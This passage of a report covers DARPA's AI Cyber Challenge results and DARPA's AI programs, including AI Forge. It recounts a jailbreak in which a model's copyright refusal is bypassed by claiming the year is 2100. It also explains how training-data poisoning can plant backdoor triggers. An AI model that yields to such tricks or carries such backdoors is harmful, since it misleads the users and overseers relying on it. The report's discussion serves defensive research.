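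An input that reliably triggers the failure is called a "proof of vulnerability". It confirms that the flaw is real and gives the system a way to test a repair. An LLM then works out the cause from the crash report and the surrounding code, and writes a patch. The system rebuilds the software, reruns the proof to check that the failure is gone, and usually runs the project's own tests to check that everything else still works. If a step fails, the LLM gets the error message and tries again. Some teams added further checks. Shellphish, which had also competed in the 2016 contest, fuzzed each patched project for another five minutes.

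The finalists combined these parts differently. Team Atlanta, led from Georgia Tech, ran several independent bug finders and eight patching agents in a system called Atlantis. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, divided the work into small, fixed steps and used mid-priced models. The team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain had an LLM write more than 90% of its code.

### Why the scoring favored patches and accuracy

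The organizers set the points by how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points, a patch up to six, and judging whether a code scanner's warning was genuine up to one. A team could also bundle related submissions into a single report on a flaw, which earned up to seven points if everything in it was right and lost up to seven if anything was wrong. Most submissions lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Carney explained the emphasis on patches by saying that much work already went into finding flaws automatically and that the gap was in developing patches.

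*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's report, gives the score for each challenge as the sum of these points times an accuracy multiplier. A team with half its submissions right lost 6% of its points, and one with 40% right lost 13%. Those figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions, which makes the loss negligible at 90% accuracy.

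This rule was lenient. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, got only 20 of its 63 patches right and still finished third. The penalty took 16.3 points off its score, enough to drop it from second place. But a volunteer maintainer who received two bad patches for every good one would probably stop reading them.

### What the systems found and fixed

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%). Many reports, including CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, give these rates as 77% and 61% because DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the total as 70. The agency later corrected the total.

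DARPA's announcement also mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of "the vulnerabilities identified", when it is the share of all planted flaws that were patched. The systems patched 80% of the 54 flaws they found, up from 68% (15 of 22) in the semifinal. The average time to patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The two rounds used different projects and rules, so the improvement doesn't measure technical progress alone.

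No single system came close to the combined result on patches. The counts in the table come from Zhang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, and exclude duplicate submissions.

| Team | Final score | Flaws found | Correct patches | Spending in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
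| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

About half of the patches in the table (99 of 202) were correct. The teams Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain submitted most of the incorrect patches, many of them in bursts on one or two challenges.

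### The $152 task

DARPA's most quoted cost figure is $152 per competition task. Kathleen Fisher, then director of I2O, called it "super, super cheap" compared with a person's time. Carney's slides from the awards ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define the figure more narrowly, as the cost of one successful proof, patch, assessment of a warning, or bundle. One repaired flaw could therefore count as three successes, for the proof, the patch, and the bundle that joined them.

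According to the slides, total spending was $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 each, that total would pay for about 2,360 successes. But the seven teams made only 590 submissions, right and wrong, excluding duplicates. DARPA's count probably includes many repeats, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Dividing the same $359,000 by the 43 synthetic vulnerabilities that the systems patched gives about $8,300 each. This overestimates what a user would pay, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work and spent some of the money finding other flaws. Theori spent about $1,600 per correct patch and Trail of Bits about $2,100. These costs may still compare well with the cost of skilled labor, but they are more than ten times the advertised figure. They also exclude two years of development and $29.5 million in prizes.

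### Eighteen, 25 or 27 real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted, though sources differ on how many. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C projects and 12 in Java. The systems had patched 11, all in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct flaws across ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27, the number of issues the security firm Ada Logics reproduced before reporting bugs to the projects' maintainers.

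The counts come from different stages of checking, and nobody has published a list that matches them item by item. The figure of 27 is the broadest because it includes bugs that turned out not to matter for security. The maintainers of Apache POI, for instance, tell users to expect errors when the software processes documents, so they don't treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Another tool had already found one of the 27, and ordinary code changes had fixed others. A reasonable estimate is that the contest turned up about 25 real bugs, of which a smaller, unknown number were security flaws.

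### What decided the contest

Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more than the runner-up, a gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to stability rather than better technology. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases, probably because of Wireshark, a network analysis tool whose compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. 42-b3yond-6ug found almost as many flaws as the winner but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted its work.

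The logs were incomplete, so some of these causes are informed guesses. Many of the study's authors belonged to Team Atlanta, and others had helped run the contest. But the finding is not flattering to the winners, which makes it more credible.

The study also tested how hard the challenges were. Ordinary parallel fuzzing, run in a laboratory with generous resources, found 34 of the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities. When given an input that triggered each flaw, a minimal patching agent correctly repaired 31, and Anthropic's general coding agent Claude Code repaired 33. The researchers judged that a team that reliably applied such standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

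This complicates Fisher's claims but does not refute them. She said on the podcast that the contest had "changed the future of cybersecurity", and that the competitors had expected traditional analysis to win but learned that AI added a great deal. The best evidence for her claims is in Java, where fuzzing alone found only four of 23 flaws. Across the two languages, the finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, many of which required inputs in complicated formats or reasoning about a recent code change. Zhang and colleagues credit these discoveries largely to LLMs. However, nobody has rerun a finalist's system without its LLM, so the size of the LLMs' contribution is uncertain.

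Incorrect patches that pass every automatic check are a more serious problem. The more accurate large submitters, Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong, and the two laboratory agents got 38–46% wrong. Some patches suppressed the crash without fixing its cause. Others changed what the software did. For example, one patch to an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The organizers caught such errors because people reviewed the patches after the contest, a protection that a company installing patches automatically would not have.

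Fisher also said that the contest pointed to a future in which "software does what it's supposed to do and nothing else". That is almost exactly the standard that Cofer described for aircraft software, and a CRS cannot establish by testing that software meets it. Winchell said, more modestly, that the technology would give defenders "a much-needed edge" in finding and patching flaws quickly and at scale.

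### From open source to usable software

Winchell also said that releasing the systems was "immediately making these tools available for cyber defenders". All seven teams published their code, but more than half a year later the systems remained "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Most depended on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which the organizers had shut down. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Every team had also built its own version of the same basic services, and outsiders could not easily combine one system's bug finder with another's patcher. There were exceptions, such as a version of the Trail of Bits system that runs on a laptop.

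DARPA had anticipated some of this difficulty. The agency and ARPA-H set aside $1.4 million to reward finalists for getting their technology into critical software, in $10,000 increments, up to $200,000 per team. But the contest itself gave teams little reason to build systems that small projects could afford to run.

Georgia Tech researchers, including members of Team Atlanta, responded with OSS-CRS, a shared platform that manages computing resources, sets a spending limit for each system, and lets systems exchange findings. It works with any project set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 projects. Moving each of Atlantis's three bug finders to the platform took between one and about four days of work. The bug finders then ran on one 32-core machine, for up to 24 hours and with $50 of LLM credit per project. Across eight projects, they found ten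 previously unknown bugs, three of them of high severity. When the paper appeared, maintainers had fixed three bugs, confirmed one, and not yet responded on the other six. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took on OSS-CRS in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

Later results are stronger evidence than the contest results because the flaws were real and outsiders judged them. By Woeste's count, the Fuzzing Brain team has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Maintainers have fixed nine of these vulnerabilities and confirmed eight more.

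Confirmation matters because maintainers have little time. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty program after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. A CRS that supplies a working proof and a tested patch saves maintainers some work, though someone still has to read the patch.

### How general AI models compare

General coding agents now handle much of what the finalists had to engineer by hand. In *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three designs used by finalists and tested them on 19 of the contest's Java flaws. The best design repaired 13, while Claude Code repaired 16 at a considerably higher cost. A patch counted as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, so some of the successful patches may contain the kinds of errors that only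 human reviewers caught in the contest.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) included that human review. The team tested ten combinations of agent and model, current as of February 2026, on the 63 synthetic vulnerabilities from the final. The best combination correctly patched about 45, compared with 33 for the 2025 version of Claude Code. Its total was slightly higher than the seven finalists' combined total, but the agents had an easier task because they were given an input that triggered each flaw and did not have to find it. Between 20% and 40% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong.

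Finding flaws has become much easier as well. Zhang and colleagues describe the performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, as "striking" in finding and repairing bugs. Project Glasswing, an effort to secure open-source software, reported in May 2026 that progress no longer depended on how fast people could find vulnerabilities. It now depended on how fast they could verify, disclose and patch them, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. None of this work compares a general model with a finalist's system at finding the same flaws. But a team starting today would probably build on a general agent and add fuzzing and validation around it, which would make much of the finalists' custom engineering unnecessary.

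Carney's decision to reward patches looks better now that repair is the harder part. Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026) reports on a September benchmark in which checking patches only against the original crash inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* reported that in a test by the password company 1Password, only 26% of AI-generated patches fully fixed the flaw without side effects. 1Password later acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have held the tools back.

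Companies are using the technology anyway, with people checking the results. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of its Chrome browser in 2026, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). LLMs drafted fixes for most of the bugs, and developers reviewed the drafts. In its announcement, Google did not report how many of the fixes later failed or broke something else.

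## From AI Forward to AI Forge: Tompkins, Winchell and the frontier AI companies

The AI Cyber Challenge was DARPA's first large joint effort with frontier AI companies, and the contestants relied on those companies' models. DARPA was used to funding technology before there was a market for it, but in AI it now had to decide what to fund when companies had more computing power and better models than the government.

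### Tompkins and AI Forward

Tompkins, who had trained as a geologist and served as an Army intelligence officer, mostly left the public case for trustworthy AI to I2O. That fits her view of the job. She said in an interview for AFCEA's *On Point* that her highest priority was keeping DARPA from becoming "a top-down, overly structured organization". She favored hiring program managers for short terms and "letting them loose".

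In March 2024, Tompkins discussed AI in terms of competition with China. Mitchell (2024), in *DARPA director cites U.S. advantages in AI race with China*, quotes her as saying that "it's never as simple as ahead or behind". She acknowledged that the Chinese government has vast data on its citizens, but saw the spread of responsibilities between government and private companies as an American strength. This left open which parts of AI research the government should do.

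I2O's goal was trustworthy AI, which DARPA described in March 2023 as AI that people can trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so". The second part is harder to achieve, because the system must deserve people's trust as well as win it.

I2O announced AI Forward early in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. The program consisted of two summer workshops for about 200 people from companies, universities and government, according to DARPA's *AI Forward Recap Q&A* (2023). Participants looked for new directions in research that would lead to trustworthy systems for national security. DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks new directions* (2023) adds that DARPA also wanted the discussions to guide its own investments.

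DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* explains that the ideas fed into further AI Exploration projects, the small, quick studies that the agency had introduced in 2018. A separate program, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), combines theory and experiment to work out when an AI system's performance can be guaranteed. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes the company's $3.7 million contract to design an evaluation framework for AIQ and run the tests.

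### What commercial models lacked

Turek, then I2O's deputy director, gave the fullest account of the agency's thinking in his March 2024 conversation at CSIS. He estimated that about 70% of DARPA's programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some way. Walker's count in 2018 was about a third. They may have counted differently, but AI had clearly spread well beyond the programs devoted to it.

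Turek argued that public research should continue because the military has less choice than companies about where it uses AI. A company looks for a quick business opportunity and a broad market, and can avoid uses where its product is not good enough, but an adversary may force the military to use AI in places it would rather not. Language models could speed up paperwork, he said, but that was "a far cry from making a life or death decision", or even from recommending one.

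Turek also said that the guardrails on language models, which are meant to prevent harmful or forbidden answers, had broken down "pretty easily". His interviewer, Gregory Allen, gave the example of a model that refuses to reproduce copyrighted text until the user says that it is the year 2100 and the copyright has expired. Turek added that commercial products are usually designed for devices with an internet connection. A military device may have none, so the whole model has to fit on it. He thought that hybrids of neural networks and explicit rules might be smaller, need less data and be easier to inspect.

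DARPA could not easily fix these problems by training a large model of its own. The leading models are trained on roughly everything on the internet, and Turek said that the government had difficulty matching that with its own data. Access to computing power was also a problem.

Turek was less sure than Highnam had been in 2019 about where the technology was going. He doubted that larger models and more data would be enough for human-level intelligence but did not rule it out, and he said he had never been more uncertain about the right technical approach. He therefore wanted DARPA to fund work that would be useful whether or not language models kept improving. His main example was better evaluation, since someone has to decide whether a system is fit for critical decisions, however it was built.

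Formal methods were another such hedge. DARPA's PROVERS program was trying to make mathematical proofs about software usable by defense programmers without doctorates in computer science. Turek also imagined a language model that would write code together with a proof of its correctness, which a computer could then check. DARPA had not funded this idea in 2024. A year later, acting director Rob McHenry promoted combining formal methods with language models at a security conference. CyberScoop's *DARPA believes AI Cyber Challenge could upend patching* (2025) reports that federal research leaders there suggested AI could help "nearly eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. The contest's results fell well short of supporting that hope, but a checked proof would catch some of the faulty patches that passed every test.

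### Winchell's priorities

Winchell had spent much of his career on military AI before he became director. He was chief engineer of Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyze surveillance imagery with machine learning, and later led the Strategic Capabilities Office's AI and autonomy portfolio, according to his official biography, DARPA's *Stephen Winchell*. He had also worked at an AI security startup. Winchell's team at Maven prepared data and built assurance tools for software that detected objects in video, radar and infrared images, Zoldi reports.

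On 3 May 2026, Winchell spoke about DARPA's role in AI at the GEOINT Symposium, a conference on satellite and mapping intelligence. Zoldi paraphrased him as saying that DARPA works on what commercial AI "cannot or will not do" and is not trying to compete with the companies that build frontier models. His examples were making AI a thousand times faster, cutting its power use by orders of magnitude, and using formal methods to verify how models behave. He also wanted DARPA to bring companies and universities together around national security problems.

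These examples are not equally convincing. Companies already have strong reasons to make models faster and cheaper to run, so DARPA contributes there only if it aims for larger improvements than companies would plan for their products, or serves devices that cannot reach a data center. Formal verification is a better fit for DARPA, because most commercial users have adopted AI without it.

Three weeks earlier, Winchell had approved a new program on how groups of AI agents can reach agreement and stay secure. It may be the one that DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) opened to proposals in June. He was also running an internal experiment that compared a program manager's judgment with that of experts who used AI to do the same tasks faster.

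Winchell said the way the Pentagon sets requirements and buys equipment kept DARPA's inventions out of military use. New technology could displace old if someone tested both fairly against what troops need, he said, but "a lot of folks don't want to set up fair tests". The problem is especially serious for AI, because it is still hard to say what a fair test of a general model would be.

### The origins of AI Forge

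AI Forge is the largest attempt so far to put this division of labor into practice. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for DARPA to lead a program on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA's partners in AI Forge are the U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

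In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, which its published account does not name, and chief AI officers from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research challenges, and DARPA's resulting report, *AI Forge*, sets out 15 of them, five in each area. The companies therefore helped write the challenges, but the White House had already chosen the areas. DARPA's account of who attended does not mention university researchers, who are to do the work and who had taken part in AI Forward.

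DARPA made the program public on 1 June 2026 in *AI Forge* (2026). It defines interpretability as making the behavior and decisions of AI systems understandable to people, adversarial robustness as keeping a system working under deliberate attack, and AI control as developing techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. XAI had already worked on explanation and GARD on attacks, but AI Forge has to deal with general-purpose models and with agents that take many steps on their own.

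### Finding the cause of a decision

The first interpretability challenge is to identify what causes a model's decisions. DARPA argues that many current methods only find correlations, which show the user that "this feature mattered". Operators need to know which mechanisms inside a model produce a decision and how those mechanisms will behave under stress.

Suppose a model labels a vehicle in an aerial photograph as a missile launcher, and a researcher finds that a part of the network that responds to snow is active whenever the model gives this label. Perhaps the model relies on snow to identify launchers, or perhaps most launchers in its training pictures stood in snow and the activity has no effect on the label. To find out, the researcher can suppress that part of the network, leave everything else alone and run the same picture again. If the label changes, the response to snow helps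 cause it. The researcher can then predict that the model will miss launchers in summer and test the prediction with new pictures.

This comes closer than the highlighted images that XAI tested to meeting Prabhakar's standard that a user should know when a system will fail. It is difficult to do at scale because a large model has a vast number of interacting parts. One part may respond to several unrelated things, and another may take over when a researcher suppresses the first. DARPA describes the existing results as academic proofs of concept and wants tools that operators can use to predict, explain and audit a model's behavior. It also hopes that researchers can use the same tools to extract undiscovered concepts from models trained on scientific data.

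Another challenge in the same group is about automating explanations. DARPA warns that "fluent but unfaithful narratives" would lead users to trust a system too much.

### Training on data that nobody can fully check

The first robustness challenge concerns training data, which DARPA considers probably impossible to guarantee as clean when a model is trained on much of the internet. An attacker could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger like those in the poisoned models that XAI's researchers studied, by publishing documents in which a rare phrase always precedes a harmful instruction. According to DARPA, the same small number of manipulated files can be enough even as the training set grows.

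DARPA therefore wants methods that work even if some of the data are bad. One such method would put a provable limit on how much any small part of the training data can affect the model. Engineers can do a simple version of this with small models by splitting the data into 101 separate parts, training one model on each, and letting the models vote. Each poisoned file can corrupt only one vote, so if the result is 80 to 21, an attacker would need at least 30 poisoned files in 30 different parts to reverse it. But nobody could afford to train 101 frontier models, and each would be worse because it was trained on so little data. The challenge is to get a comparable guarantee from a single large model.

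DARPA also asks for training methods that are less sensitive to poisoning and for tests that reveal a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the files that caused it. Researchers must state which attacks they are defending against. Crudely contaminated web pages pose a different problem from files that an expert has optimized to escape detection. An attacker may strike during initial training or later, when developers refine the model.

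### Who chooses and who pays

DARPA first asked universities to describe their abilities and gave them three weeks to respond. It received nearly 130 responses, one from each institution. The forum that will manage the research has since opened. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers it, and the software company GovSignals operates its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026.

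Each university, whatever its size, may submit one five-page proposal per cycle, on one challenge. A Governing Council led by DARPA and NSF picks some of the teams to present at a Pitch Day and makes the final selection. Riverside then negotiates the contracts. Each project lasts up to 12 months and ends with a demonstration for the council.

The AI Forge awards are small. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) anticipated several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. GovSignals reported a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million per project, which is not much more than the $1 million limit for an AI Exploration study in 2018. If "several" means fewer than ten, the awards would probably total less than $30 million a year, under 1% of DARPA's budget of roughly $4 billion.

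Those figures exclude the most valuable part of the arrangement, the computing power and model credits that researchers are to receive separately. In the talk *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), program manager Matthew Marge described the opportunity as drawing on "$3T already spent". If that works, a small university team could run experiments it could never have paid for. In DARPA's announcement, Marge argued that universities do deep research and train people, companies have large models and computers, and some risky work needs both. DARPA adds that many national security problems have no immediate commercial payoff, so companies neglect them.

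Outside DARPA, Kraprayoon (2025) made part of this case a year before the launch. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argued that government and business both need confidence that AI is reliable and secure, and that getting it will take research on understanding and evaluating unexpected model behavior. But the commercial gap is narrower than DARPA's wording suggests. Frontier companies have their own interpretability teams and study data poisoning, because these problems affect ordinary customers too. They have less reason to pay for the evidence a military certification official would need, or for systems that must keep working while an enemy attacks them.

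Model credits may also be the wrong kind of help for some of the research. Credits normally let a researcher send a model questions and read its answers, but the work on causes requires access to the network itself. GovSignals tells applicants to estimate the cloud computing or credits they need, but does not mention access to the internals of companies' models. Teams could study models whose developers have published the weights, though their findings might not hold for the strongest closed models. A separate challenge, on tracing failures that develop over many steps, avoids this problem by assuming that the researcher cannot see inside the model.

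### What the companies get

According to Marge, the companies sit on a scientific advisory board, provide credits and computing power, and help choose projects. The Governing Council makes the final decision on projects. In return for their contributions, the companies get access to intellectual property, early software and potential recruits, and DARPA can help them obtain clearances for secure facilities. DARPA also offers them the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". Firms that want to sell models to the military would thus have a say in how the military checks those models.

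DARPA intends the results to be public. It told universities not to take part if they would not share intellectual property with the other participants, and GovSignals encourages a license that lets anyone reuse the software. Open results are useful to small companies and outside critics as well as to the firms on the board. However, DARPA listed publication restrictions among the government contract terms that can delay a university's signature, and it asked universities to explain which terms delay them. The projects count as fundamental research, which academics are normally free to publish.

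### The second cycle

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months because the field moves quickly. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a later version of the forum's site, lists nine challenges for the second cycle, down from 15. It adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which includes checking scientific results from systems that exceed human expertise, a problem previously covered under interpretability. The interpretability challenges now focus on detecting failures early and finding their causes, and the robustness challenges give more weight to recovering after an attack. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

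The shorter list should make it easier to compare proposals. But a project can last a year, so DARPA may revise the list twice before a team finishes. This matters little if the old problem is still important. Training-data poisoning probably is, although it no longer has its own named challenge.

In August the forum's site showed no active projects or published results. The later version gave 23 October as the date for a new schedule and listed no awards from the first cycle.
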